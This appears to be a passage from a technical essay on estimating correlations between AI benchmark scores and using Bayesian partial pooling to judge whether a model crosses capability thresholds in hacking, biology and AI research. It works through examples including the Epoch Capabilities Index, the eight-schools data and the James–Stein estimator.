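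Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, but training on that data could also generalise widely. A cleaner test would be whether a benchmark unlike anything in the training data still correlates with general capability, but outsiders can't easily identify such a benchmark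 because they don't know what the training data contains.

The difference matters for capability thresholds. A correlation estimated from past models should hold for the next one in a deep world, but in a contingent world it holds only as long as developers keep working on all capabilities together. It would no longer hold if a developer trained a model heavily on hacking and not on biology.

Other studies disagree on the number of dimensions, partly because they use different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors for 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. Those benchmarks measure behaviors such as refusing harmful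 requests and telling the truth, so we can infer little from them about dangerous abilities, but they show that scores on AI tests aren't always strongly correlated.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests that the scale used for the scores also matters. Across 4,395 open models, the average rank correlation between 19 sets of reasoning questions was 0.64. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks about recalling facts from a list. Kearns then used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, allows each test some noise of its own. With plain percentage scores, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns attributes this factor to model size and presents a statistical model that takes size into account, in which the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and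 14%. But the statistical model also corrects the scores for guessing and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When Kearns changed only the scale and left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Correlating columns wastes much of the data, because most models have taken only some of the tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare test-takers who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802. Epoch's public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

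1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

which uses one number for each model, its capability C_m, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty D_b and its slope α_b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

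The data alone can't fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which gives each capability a posterior distribution. It estimates common priors for the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels from the data, but it gives the capabilities flat priors, so it does not pull one AI model's capability towards another's.

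The index is a poor source for estimating how strongly abilities are correlated because it assumes they are perfectly correlated. It gives each AI model only one number, so a model that is better at one benchmark must be better at all of them, and any exception counts as noise. This is the extreme assumption that lowered the probability from 97% to 20% in the three-test example at the end of the previous section. In practice, not all exceptions are noise. Ho and colleagues found that their formula explained 81% of the variance, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on working out locations from images. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities.

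Epoch also publishes maths and software versions of the index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 on maths and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general index of 164 but led on software with 167.

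The hacking version, called the Cyber ECI, needs an extra step because the general index includes almost no hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) built the first version from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The current version adds 34 hacking benchmarks to the general set and fits them all together with the older least-squares method. Epoch then holds the benchmarks' fitted difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates each model's hacking capability from the hacking benchmarks alone.

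A domain index can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index. This common rise would also make a simple correlation between the Cyber ECI and the general index a misleading estimate of how strongly the abilities are correlated.

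### Four abilities instead of one

A Bayesian extension of the index, from September 2026, describes each test-taker by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine levels of human skill as well as AI models, because people find some puzzles easy that AI models find hard, and a single ability score can't describe both groups.

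The four abilities were roughly abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that the correlations between the abilities are below 1.

Only 6% of the table had scores, an average of about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fitted those scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers added a rule that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, but the runs still disagreed. They then added a prior expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last, with larger improvements after longer gaps. After that, all ten runs found the same four abilities, though four of them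 settled on a second solution that placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agent tasks.

These priors are reasonable, but they make the statistical model less useful for estimating correlations. If a new AI model has few scores, the expectation of improvement raises its estimates on all four abilities, so the abilities may look more correlated than the scores alone would justify.

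### Hacking, biology and AI research

There seems to be no published estimate of the correlations among tests of hacking, biology and AI research, the ones that matter for the capability thresholds. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index values for 264 models. Cybench and ExploitBench are hacking tests, and PostTrainBench covers one part of AI research, the further training of language models. None of the 59 is specifically about dangerous biology.

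The four-ability model grouped multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry with science exams, separately from long agent tasks such as software engineering. Tests of hacking and AI research are also mostly agent tasks, so they may correlate more with each other than with a multiple-choice biology test. A biology test in which an AI must plan and troubleshoot an experiment over many steps could differ from both kinds.

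A developer could estimate the correlation directly by running the same ten tests on all its past models. This would also avoid relying on public tables, where developers choose which scores to publish. Leaving out weak results hides uneven performance across tests, which would lower the correlation. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Even a complete table would need corrections for release date and noise, and a single developer would have few models to include.

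### Correcting for release date

Newer models are usually better at everything. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Two benchmarks can therefore be highly correlated across several years of models even if they are uncorrelated among models of the same age. In the invented table at the start of this section, the overall correlation is 0.7, but among the three models from 2024 it is −0.5. A real example is one of Epoch's benchmarks, which includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

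Partial correlation removes the straight-line effect of a third variable. If r₁₂ is the correlation between two benchmarks, and r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their correlations with release date, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁ₜ · r₂ₜ)/√((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²)).

Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and each has a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 with release date. Their partial correlation, controlling for release date, is (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.25, so nearly all of the original correlation came from progress over time.

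The correction has had a smaller effect on real data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science, fitted a line of score against release date for each benchmark, and kept only each model's distance from the line. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, which means it had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.85 with the scores, so the invented 0.8 is realistic. After the correction, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the correction, but that average seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component with 90% of the variance implies an average of about 0.87. Date alone would have produced a correlation of only roughly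 0.6, which is why the benchmarks were still strongly correlated after the correction.

Model size has a similar effect. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Whether to control for the date depends on what the prior already includes. A developer testing a new model in late 2026 can centre the prior on what models of that date usually achieve. The partial correlation is then the relevant one, because it measures whether models that beat expectations in hacking also tend to beat them in biology. Using the raw correlation with this prior would count general progress twice.

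The correlation may also change over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among the next seven, and 0.43 among the four after that. The drop could mean that models have become more specialised since developers started training them to reason at length. It could also be chance, since four models are far too few to tell.

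### Too few models

A correlation between benchmarks is estimated imprecisely when only a few models are tested. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A correlation of 0.73 gives z = 0.93. With five models, the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval is −0.46 to 2.31 for z and −0.43 to 0.98 for the correlation. The interval for the correlation would be 0.50 to 0.86 with 30 models and 0.62 to 0.81 with 100.

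Epoch's minimum was five, and many of its pairs presumably had more. The median over all pairs is also steadier than any single pair's correlation, although errors don't fully average out because the pairs share models. But a prior for ten particular tests needs the correlations between those tests, and a median over other benchmarks is only a rough substitute.

Small samples can also make a general factor look better supported than it is. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, the first component explained 48.7% of the variance, about the same share as in Epoch's analysis. The share fell to 40.8% when the audit used ranks instead of scores, and parallel analysis then found no component larger than chance would produce. The components also changed when the audit left out Meta's models. The paper concludes that a general safety factor cannot be inferred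 from these results.

Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 architectures between them, and many were probably closely related. Treating them as independent would therefore make the intervals far too narrow.

### Correcting for noise

Noise usually works in the opposite direction from release date. Independent errors in two columns of scores make their correlation smaller than that of the true abilities. To correct for this, a researcher needs each benchmark's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences between models. The correction is

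ability correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

In the previous section's example, true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points and each score had a standard error of 5, so each test's reliability was 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.64 by 0.8 gives the true correlation of 0.8.

The correction is negligible for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but it matters for a test like OpenAI's with 22 hacking targets. At a score near 45%, the standard error is 10.6 points. If the true abilities of the models in the table had a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability would be 400/(400 + 113) = 0.78. If the models were all recent and similar, so that the standard deviation was only 10 points, the reliability would be 0.47. Reliability also depends on the test's design. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading a fixed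 number of questions over many levels of difficulty lets a benchmark distinguish a wider range of models, but with more noise at each level.

Removing the effect of release date makes noise a larger share of the remaining variance, because it removes true differences between models but not noise. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.25, date accounts for 64% of each benchmark's variance. Suppose noise accounts for another 10%, so the reliability is 0.9 before removing the effect of date. Of the 36% that remains afterward, 26 points are true differences and 10 are noise, so the reliability falls to 26/36 = 0.72. Correcting for noise then raises the partial correlation to 0.25/0.72 = 0.35.

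The correction can return a correlation above 1 if the reliabilities are too low. When there are few models, the interval is already too wide, and the division widens it further. The correction also assumes that the errors on the two benchmarks are independent. If they are not, the researcher must first subtract the covariance of the errors from the covariance of the scores, which requires a separate estimate of the error correlation.

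### Estimating error correlation

When two scores come from the same tasks, the results on each task are enough to estimate their error correlation. A table with one score per model and benchmark is not enough, because error correlation describes how scores would vary together if the same models were tested again. Suppose two releases of a model attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 40, neither solves 30, and each solves 15 that the other fails, so both score 55%. If their successes were independent, the share of tasks solved by both would be about 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. The actual share is 40%, which is 9.75 points higher. Dividing 0.0975 by the variance of a single result, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, gives an error correlation of 0.39.

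Resampling gives the same answer and also works for more complicated scores. The tester draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates both releases' scores on that draw. The estimate is the correlation between the two releases' scores across several thousand such draws. If the tasks come in clusters, the tester draws whole clusters instead.

When two tests have separate tasks, the tester can run both on one model in, say, 20 sessions and correlate the scores across sessions. The correlation should be close to zero unless something affects both tests in the same session, such as an overloaded server that cuts off long answers. Twenty sessions give only a rough check, because the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44 even if the true correlation is zero. Repeated runs also miss any fault that is present every time, such as a bug that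 takes 10 points off every score, because a constant shift doesn't change the correlation. To find such a fault, someone has to rerun the tests with independently written software.

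## How partial pooling works

A tester with scores on ten tests can estimate the ten true abilities in three ways. With no pooling, the tester estimates each ability from that test's score alone. With complete pooling, the tester assumes that all ten abilities are equal and uses the average score to estimate each one. With partial pooling, or shrinkage, the tester moves each score part of the way towards the average, and moves noisier scores further.

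The ten invented results from the first section average 56.5%, with a high of 65% (Hacking A) and a low of 46% (AI research C). No pooling leaves both scores unchanged, and complete pooling replaces both with 56.5%. Partial pooling, using the method described below, changes the 65% to 59.6% and the 46% to 52.6%.

### The two-level normal model

The simplest multilevel model has one line for the noise and one for the true abilities:

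y_j ~ N(θ_j, σ_y²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, σ_θ²)

Here y_j is the score on test j, θ_j is the true ability behind it, and N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The noise in a score is σ_y. The true abilities vary around a common mean μ with a standard deviation of σ_θ, the between-test spread. The course notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* point out that the other two methods are special cases. A spread of zero gives complete pooling, and an infinite spread gives no pooling.

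Suppose for now that the tester knows μ, σ_y and σ_θ. The posterior for θ_j is proportional to the second line's probability times the first's:

exp(−(θ_j − μ)²/(2σ_θ²)) × exp(−(y_j − θ_j)²/(2σ_y²))

The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ_j, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean and standard deviation:

posterior mean = (y_j/σ_y² + μ/σ_θ²)/(1/σ_y² + 1/σ_θ²)

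posterior sd = 1/√(1/σ_y² + 1/σ_θ²)

The mean is a weighted average of the score and the common mean, and each weight is one over a variance. A shorter form uses w = σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_y²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences:

posterior mean = μ + w(y_j − μ)

posterior sd = σ_y√w

So w is the fraction of a score's distance from the average that survives pooling.

In the ten-test example, the scores have a variance of 39.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points accounts for 25 of that, which leaves 14.4 for real differences. So σ_θ is about 3.8 points and w is 0.37. The table shows four of the ten tests. The "alone" column uses a flat prior, which treats every ability as equally likely beforehand.

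| Test | Score | Pooled estimate | Probability above 50%, alone | Probability above 50%, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking A | 65.0% | 59.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Hacking C | 58.5% | 57.2% | 96% | 99% |
| AI research B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 79% | 97% |
| AI research C | 46.0% | 52.6% | 21% | 81% |

Pooling made none of these tests stricter. The group's average is above the threshold, so pooling pulls low scores up towards the average, and even a score of 46% then indicates that the threshold has probably been crossed. If the average had been 40%, pooling would have pulled high scores down below the threshold. The result for AI research C is only as reliable as the assumption that hacking, biology and AI research abilities come from one distribution, which a later section examines.

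### Differences between tests

Pooling always makes a difference between two tests look less certain. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the ability behind test j is higher than the one behind test k. With no pooling, the difference in scores is y_j − y_k and its standard error is √2·σ_y, so the z-score is

z = (y_j − y_k)/(√2·σ_y).

After pooling, the common mean cancels and the difference becomes w(y_j − y_k). Its posterior standard deviation is √2·σ_y·√w. Dividing one by the other gives the old z-score times √w, which is the same as

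z × 1/√(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²).

With σ_y = 10 and σ_θ = 5, w is 0.2 and the factor is 0.447. A z-score of 2.5, which is significant on its own at the 0.05 level, becomes 1.12. The gap shrinks from 35.4 points to 7.1, while its standard deviation falls only from 14.1 to 6.3.

Pooling multiplies the gap between estimates by w and the standard deviation by √w. Because w is below 1, √w is larger than w, so the estimates draw together faster than their uncertainties shrink. The variance shrinks by the same factor as the gap, although Gelman and colleagues write at one point that the variances shrink "much more slowly" than the estimates. The smaller the real spread relative to the noise, the smaller w is, so pooling reduces differences most when they are most likely to be due to chance.

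### Eight schools

The standard example of partial pooling comes from Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*. Eight American high schools each ran a separate randomised experiment on coaching for the SAT, a university admissions test. The effects are in points on the verbal part, which ran from 200 to 800, and eight points is about one more correct answer. The table gives the data and the results of a Bayesian multilevel model, both from Gelman and colleagues, with the highest raw effect first:

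| School | Raw effect | Posterior mean | Standard error | Posterior sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| H | 12 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| C | −3 | 6 | 16 | 8 |

The raw effects range from −3 to 28, but the posterior means only range from 5 to 11. The gap between the highest and the lowest fell to about a fifth of its size, from 31 points to 6, while the average uncertainty fell by less than half, from 12.5 to 7.1. None of the differences between schools is close to significant after pooling. (Gelman and colleagues also ran repeated simulations based on these schools, which the next section covers.)

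Pooling also changed the order of the schools. School C had the lowest raw effect, but School E had the lowest posterior mean. C's standard error of 16 is nearly twice E's, so C's estimate moved much further towards the average. A's lead over G shrank from 10 points to one. The order can't change if every test has the same noise and the same prior.

### Learning the between-test spread

The between-test spread σ_θ controls the amount of pooling, and the tester has to estimate it from the same few results. The basic method is the subtraction used above for the ten tests, in which the tester measures how much the scores vary and subtracts the variation expected from noise.

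For the eight schools, nothing is left after the subtraction. Complete pooling, which gives more weight to the more precise experiments, puts the common effect at 7.7 points. Dividing each school's distance from 7.7 by that school's standard error, squaring the results and adding them up gives 4.7. This sum would average 7 if coaching had the same true effect everywhere. The schools therefore differ less than noise alone would usually make them differ, and the most likely value of σ_θ is zero.

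But other values of σ_θ fit nearly as well. The likelihood of a given σ_θ is the probability of the data if that were the true spread. With a flat prior on the common mean, the likelihood at 5 points is 80% of its value at zero, falling to 40% at 10 points and 5% at 20. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, notes that data can never rule out a spread of zero in such a model, because the likelihood is always positive there.

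Large spreads are hard to rule out when there are few groups. For J groups, the likelihood eventually falls in proportion to 1/σ_θ^(J−1) as σ_θ grows. With two groups, it falls as 1/σ_θ, which has an infinite integral, so a flat prior on σ_θ gives no valid posterior. Three groups are enough for a valid posterior, but when Gelman reanalysed only the first three schools, the posterior had a very long tail of implausibly large spreads, which would lead to too little pooling.

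Gelman's remedy was a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points. Its density is highest at zero and falls slowly, so very large spreads are unlikely under it, but strong data can outweigh it. He recommends starting with a flat prior on σ_θ and switching to something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

Another common choice, the inverse-gamma prior on σ_θ², can look neutral while largely determining the estimates. One version puts most of its probability on spreads between 0.5 and 5 points, where the eight schools' likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior closely follows the prior. The schools' estimates then move closer together than with a flat prior. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that very small spreads caused convergence problems, especially with half-t priors, the family that includes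 the half-Cauchy.

Ten tests are too few to estimate σ_θ precisely. With a flat prior on σ_θ, the ten invented scores give it a 95% credible interval from about 0.3 to 11 points. Pooling is almost complete if σ_θ is 0.3, whereas a score keeps 83% of its distance from the average if σ_θ is 11.

More data on one test can also change how far the estimates for the others move toward the average. Using data from the programme for premature infants, Gelman and colleagues enlarged one site's sample from 138 children to 300 by resampling, keeping its estimated effect unchanged. They found that overall uncertainty went up, because the larger sample gave stronger evidence that the true effects differed between sites, which made their average less certain.

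### Full Bayes and empirical Bayes

A tester can fix μ and σ_θ in advance, estimate them from the data and treat the estimates as exact (empirical Bayes), or give them priors of their own (full Bayes). Full Bayes averages the results over all plausible values of μ and σ_θ. The course text *Chapter 6 Hierarchical models* notes that "Bayesian hierarchical model" usually means full Bayes.

Empirical Bayes and full Bayes can give different answers. For the eight schools, the most likely spread is zero, so empirical Bayes gives every school the same effect of 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1. This rules out the possibility that coaching worked better at School A than at School C. Full Bayes also averages over larger spreads, which produces the posterior means in the table, from 5 to 11.

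The pooled column for the ten tests used empirical Bayes. Full Bayes with flat priors on μ and σ_θ hardly changes the estimates (AI research C goes from 52.6% to 52.3%). But the standard deviation for AI research C rises from 3.0 to 4.2 points, and the probability that it is above the threshold falls from 81% to 73%. Empirical Bayes leaves out the possibility that the true spread is large, in which case the score of 46% deserves more weight. With hundreds of tests the difference would be small, but developers usually have about ten or twenty.

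### The James–Stein result

Pooling can be justified even without assuming that the true values come from a common distribution. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that with three or more normal estimates, a form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than no pooling, whatever the true values are. Measure k independent scores in units of their standard error, pick any target in advance, and let S be the sum of the scores' squared distances from the target. Each estimate then keeps this fraction of its distance from the target:

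1 − (k − 2)/S

Without pooling, the expected total squared error is k. With the James–Stein formula, it is 2 if the true values all equal the target, and it rises towards k, but never above it, as they move away. For ten tests, the formula could therefore reduce the expected error from 10 to as little as 2.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) showed that the formula is a form of empirical Bayes. If the true values come from a normal distribution around the target, (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1 − w. When the target is the average of the scores, k − 3 replaces k − 2. On the ten invented tests, this version keeps 51% of each score's distance from the average, compared with 37% for the simple subtraction above. Both methods are reasonable, so the gap between them is another sign that ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.

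Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average and cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. The pooled estimate was closer than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18.

One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good. The formula cut his .400 average to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. The theorem covers only the total error, and a single estimate can get much worse. With 18 players, the expected squared error for one of them can be as much as 4.6 times what it would be without pooling. Efron and Morris reduced this to 1.52 times by limiting how far any estimate can move, while keeping 80% of the overall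 gain. That version put Clemente at .351.

The Clemente problem is serious for capability thresholds because the tests are meant to find models with one exceptional ability, and a method can lower total error by underestimating that ability.

### Pass-or-fail tasks

The normal model treats the noise in each score as known, which works poorly for short tests. If an AI model solves none of the twelve tasks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so partial pooling would treat the score of 0% as exact and leave it unchanged.

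A better version works with the number of passes. If test j has n_j tasks and the AI model passes s_j of them,

s_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)) ~ N(μ, σ_θ²)

The logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), maps the range from 0% to 100% onto the whole number line, so a normal distribution on this scale never gives an impossible ability. Suppose the estimates from the other tests are μ = 0 and σ_θ = 1, which puts about two-thirds of abilities between 27% and 73%. For the test with no passes out of twelve, the posterior mean for p is then about 15%.

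A spread on the logit scale is easier to interpret when converted to probabilities. *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* simulates a basketball player who makes 45% of his free throws in an average game, with a spread of 0.5 between games on the logit scale. Games at twice that spread below and above the average have success rates of 23% and 69%. The notes include the caveat that this approach assumes every throw within a game has the same chance of success.

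An extra term in the statistical model can account for differences in difficulty between tasks in a capability test. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models carry grammatical habits from one language to another, analysed 72 separately trained models. It modelled each answer's logit as the average for its experimental condition, plus one term for the question and another for the training run. The question terms and the run terms each had their own spread, with a half-normal prior (the right half of a bell curve centred on zero).

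The same design would suit a developer who tests successive releases on the same tasks. The question terms would account for the chance selection of tasks, which affects every release's score and produced the error correlation of 0.64 in the second section's example.

### Tests within domains

So far, one common distribution has covered all ten tests. If hacking tests resemble each other more than they resemble biology tests, a third level can allow for this. For test j in domain d:

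θ_jd ~ N(φ_d, σ_θ²)

φ_d ~ N(μ, σ_φ²)

Each test's estimate moves towards its domain's average φ_d, and each domain's average moves towards the overall mean μ. Two tests in the same domain share φ_d, which gives their true abilities a correlation of σ_φ²/(σ_φ² + σ_θ²). Tests in different domains are uncorrelated around μ.

The ten invented scores average 58.9% in hacking, 55.5% in biology and 54.3% in AI research. These averages differ less than variation within domains alone would typically produce, so the most likely value of the between-domain spread σ_φ is zero. This is weak evidence because three domains, like Gelman's three schools, are too few to estimate the spread well. The prior on σ_φ will therefore largely determine how much the hacking results affect the biology estimates.

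A tester can avoid the problem by not pooling between domains. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the subdomains within each domain a shared prior but treats the domains as independent. A strong hacking result then cannot affect a biology estimate, even if the two abilities are related.

Some data have overlapping groups instead of nested ones. *DEPART* (2026) analyses accuracy by model, benchmark and language, where every language appears under every model and benchmark. Its statistical model has a separate spread for languages, for combinations of language and model, and for combinations of language and benchmark. Gelman and colleagues used a similar model for the premature infants, with eight sites and eight cognitive tests. They also let the average effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether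 the test was verbal, so each estimate moved towards the average for tests of its kind.

### A correlated prior for hacking, biology and AI research

A covariance matrix is more flexible than nested levels, because each pair of domains can have its own correlation. Let θ be the list of a model's true abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. The prior is

θ ~ N(m, Σ)

where m lists the expected abilities. The diagonal of the matrix Σ contains the three variances, and each other entry is a covariance, such as ρ_HB·σ_H·σ_B for hacking and biology. If y is the list of scores and E is the covariance matrix of their errors, the posterior mean is

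m + Σ(Σ + E)⁻¹(y − m).

With a single test, this reduces to μ + w(y − μ). Of the two kinds of correlation from the second section, ability correlation goes in Σ and error correlation goes in E.

To estimate the correlations in Σ, the tester needs results from several AI models, because one model's three scores are only a single observation of the three abilities together. Similarly, when Gelman and colleagues let a programme's effects on lighter and heavier babies be correlated, they had eight sites from which to estimate the correlation. With few past models, the prior on Σ will matter too. Gelman warns that the usual choice, the inverse-Wishart distribution, has problems similar to those of the inverse-gamma.

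For example, a developer expects a new model to have an ability of 45% in both hacking and biology, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each and a correlation of 0.7 between them. The threshold in each domain is 50%. The model scores 65% on a hacking test with a standard error of 5 points, and 48% on a shorter biology test with a standard error of 10 points. The errors on the two tests are independent.

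Using only the biology result, w is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The estimate is 45 + 0.5 × 3 = 46.5%, and the probability of being above the threshold is 31%.

Now add the hacking result. For hacking, w is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so the score of 65% raises the hacking estimate from 45% to 61%, which is 16 points above expectation. With a correlation of 0.7 and equal standard deviations, the developer should expect biology to be 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 points higher as well, at 56.2%. The variance of the biology ability falls from 100 to 100 − 70²/125 = 60.8. This is the new prior for biology, and the biology score then pulls it back down:

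56.2 + (60.8/160.8) × (48 − 56.2) = 53.1%

The probability that the model is above the biology threshold is now 69%, although it scored below that threshold. The biology result also slightly lowers the hacking estimate, from 61% to 60.3%.

The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Biology estimate | Probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.5% | 31% |
| 0.35 | 49.4% | 46% |
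| 0.7 | 53.1% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 56.4% | 90% |

In the previous section's example, correcting for release date and noise lowered the observed correlation between two benchmarks from 0.73 to 0.35. A developer who had already used release date to set the expected abilities, but put the uncorrected correlation into Σ, would report a probability of about 70% instead of the correct 46%.

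## The argument that shrinkage replaces corrections

Gelman and colleagues accept that multiple comparisons can cause errors. They blame the practice of estimating every effect separately, and they argue that a multilevel model removes the cause. Their argument has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. True effects and differences are almost never exactly zero, so the Type 1 error rate is the wrong target. Errors of sign and size matter more.
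2. The true values come from a common distribution, which the data can estimate.
3. Shrinkage towards that distribution removes most spurious comparisons.
4. A separate correction is therefore unnecessary.

The argument was developed mainly for education research, where people compare schools, sites or states with each other. Testing an AI model against a capability threshold instead means comparing it with a fixed value, and this difference matters most for the first and last premises.

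### 1. True effects are almost never exactly zero

A classical correction limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. In most of Gelman and colleagues' examples, the null hypothesis is that an effect or a difference is exactly zero, and they doubt that this is ever true. Two American states never have exactly the same average ability in maths, so rejecting the hypothesis that they do cannot be a mistake. The slides for an earlier talk, *Why we (usually) don’t worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009), give another reason: "I don’t mind being wrong 5% of the time".

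Gelman, Hill and Yajima prefer to count two other kinds of error. A Type S (sign) error means confidently claiming the wrong sign for a difference, for example that a programme works better in Miami than in New York when the reverse is true. A Type M (magnitude) error means claiming that a small effect is large, or that a large one is near zero.

Noisy data make both errors more likely. Suppose an AI model's true ability is 51%, one point above a line at 50%, and its score has a standard error of 5 points. The model needs a score of 58.2% to pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level, so any passing score is at least eight times as far above the line as the model's true ability. If the true ability were equally likely to be 49% or 51%, about 30% of passing results would have the wrong sign, meaning that the true ability was below the line.

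One objection is that a difference can be so close to zero that the null hypothesis is true for practical purposes. Gelman and colleagues reply that the states' scores also rule out near-zero differences, and that classical corrections widen the intervals without using this evidence. This is a good reply for the states, but its strength depends on the data. Gelman and colleagues concede that effects in genetics can plausibly be exactly zero, and that a correction "may not be such a bad idea" in one of their own examples.

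The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa studied about 2,000 Americans and found that 52% of the babies of "very attractive" parents were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else. The p-value was 0.015. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 comparisons that Kanazawa could have made with the same data, which would give a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Real differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point, so the null hypothesis is nearly true. A Bayesian analysis with a prior based on that knowledge gave only a 58% probability that attractive parents have more daughters at all. Neither method supports the finding, but the Bayesian analysis relies on prior knowledge about sex ratios and doesn't use the number of comparisons.

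The null hypothesis for a capability threshold is that the model's ability is at or below the threshold, so it is often true. A false alarm is a sign error, because the tester claims that the model is above the threshold when it is below. The opposite sign error is to claim with confidence that the model is below the threshold when it is above. Misses include this second error and also cases where the model is above the threshold but the tester calls the result inconclusive. A developer who follows Gelman and colleagues in worrying about sign errors must therefore still worry about false alarms.

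A weaker version of the premise applies to thresholds. Ten uncorrected tests have a 40% chance of a false alarm only if all ten abilities are just below their thresholds. If they were all 5 points below, the chance would be 4%. The family-wise guarantee covers the worst case, which a developer may have good reason to think is unlikely.

### 2. The true values come from a common distribution

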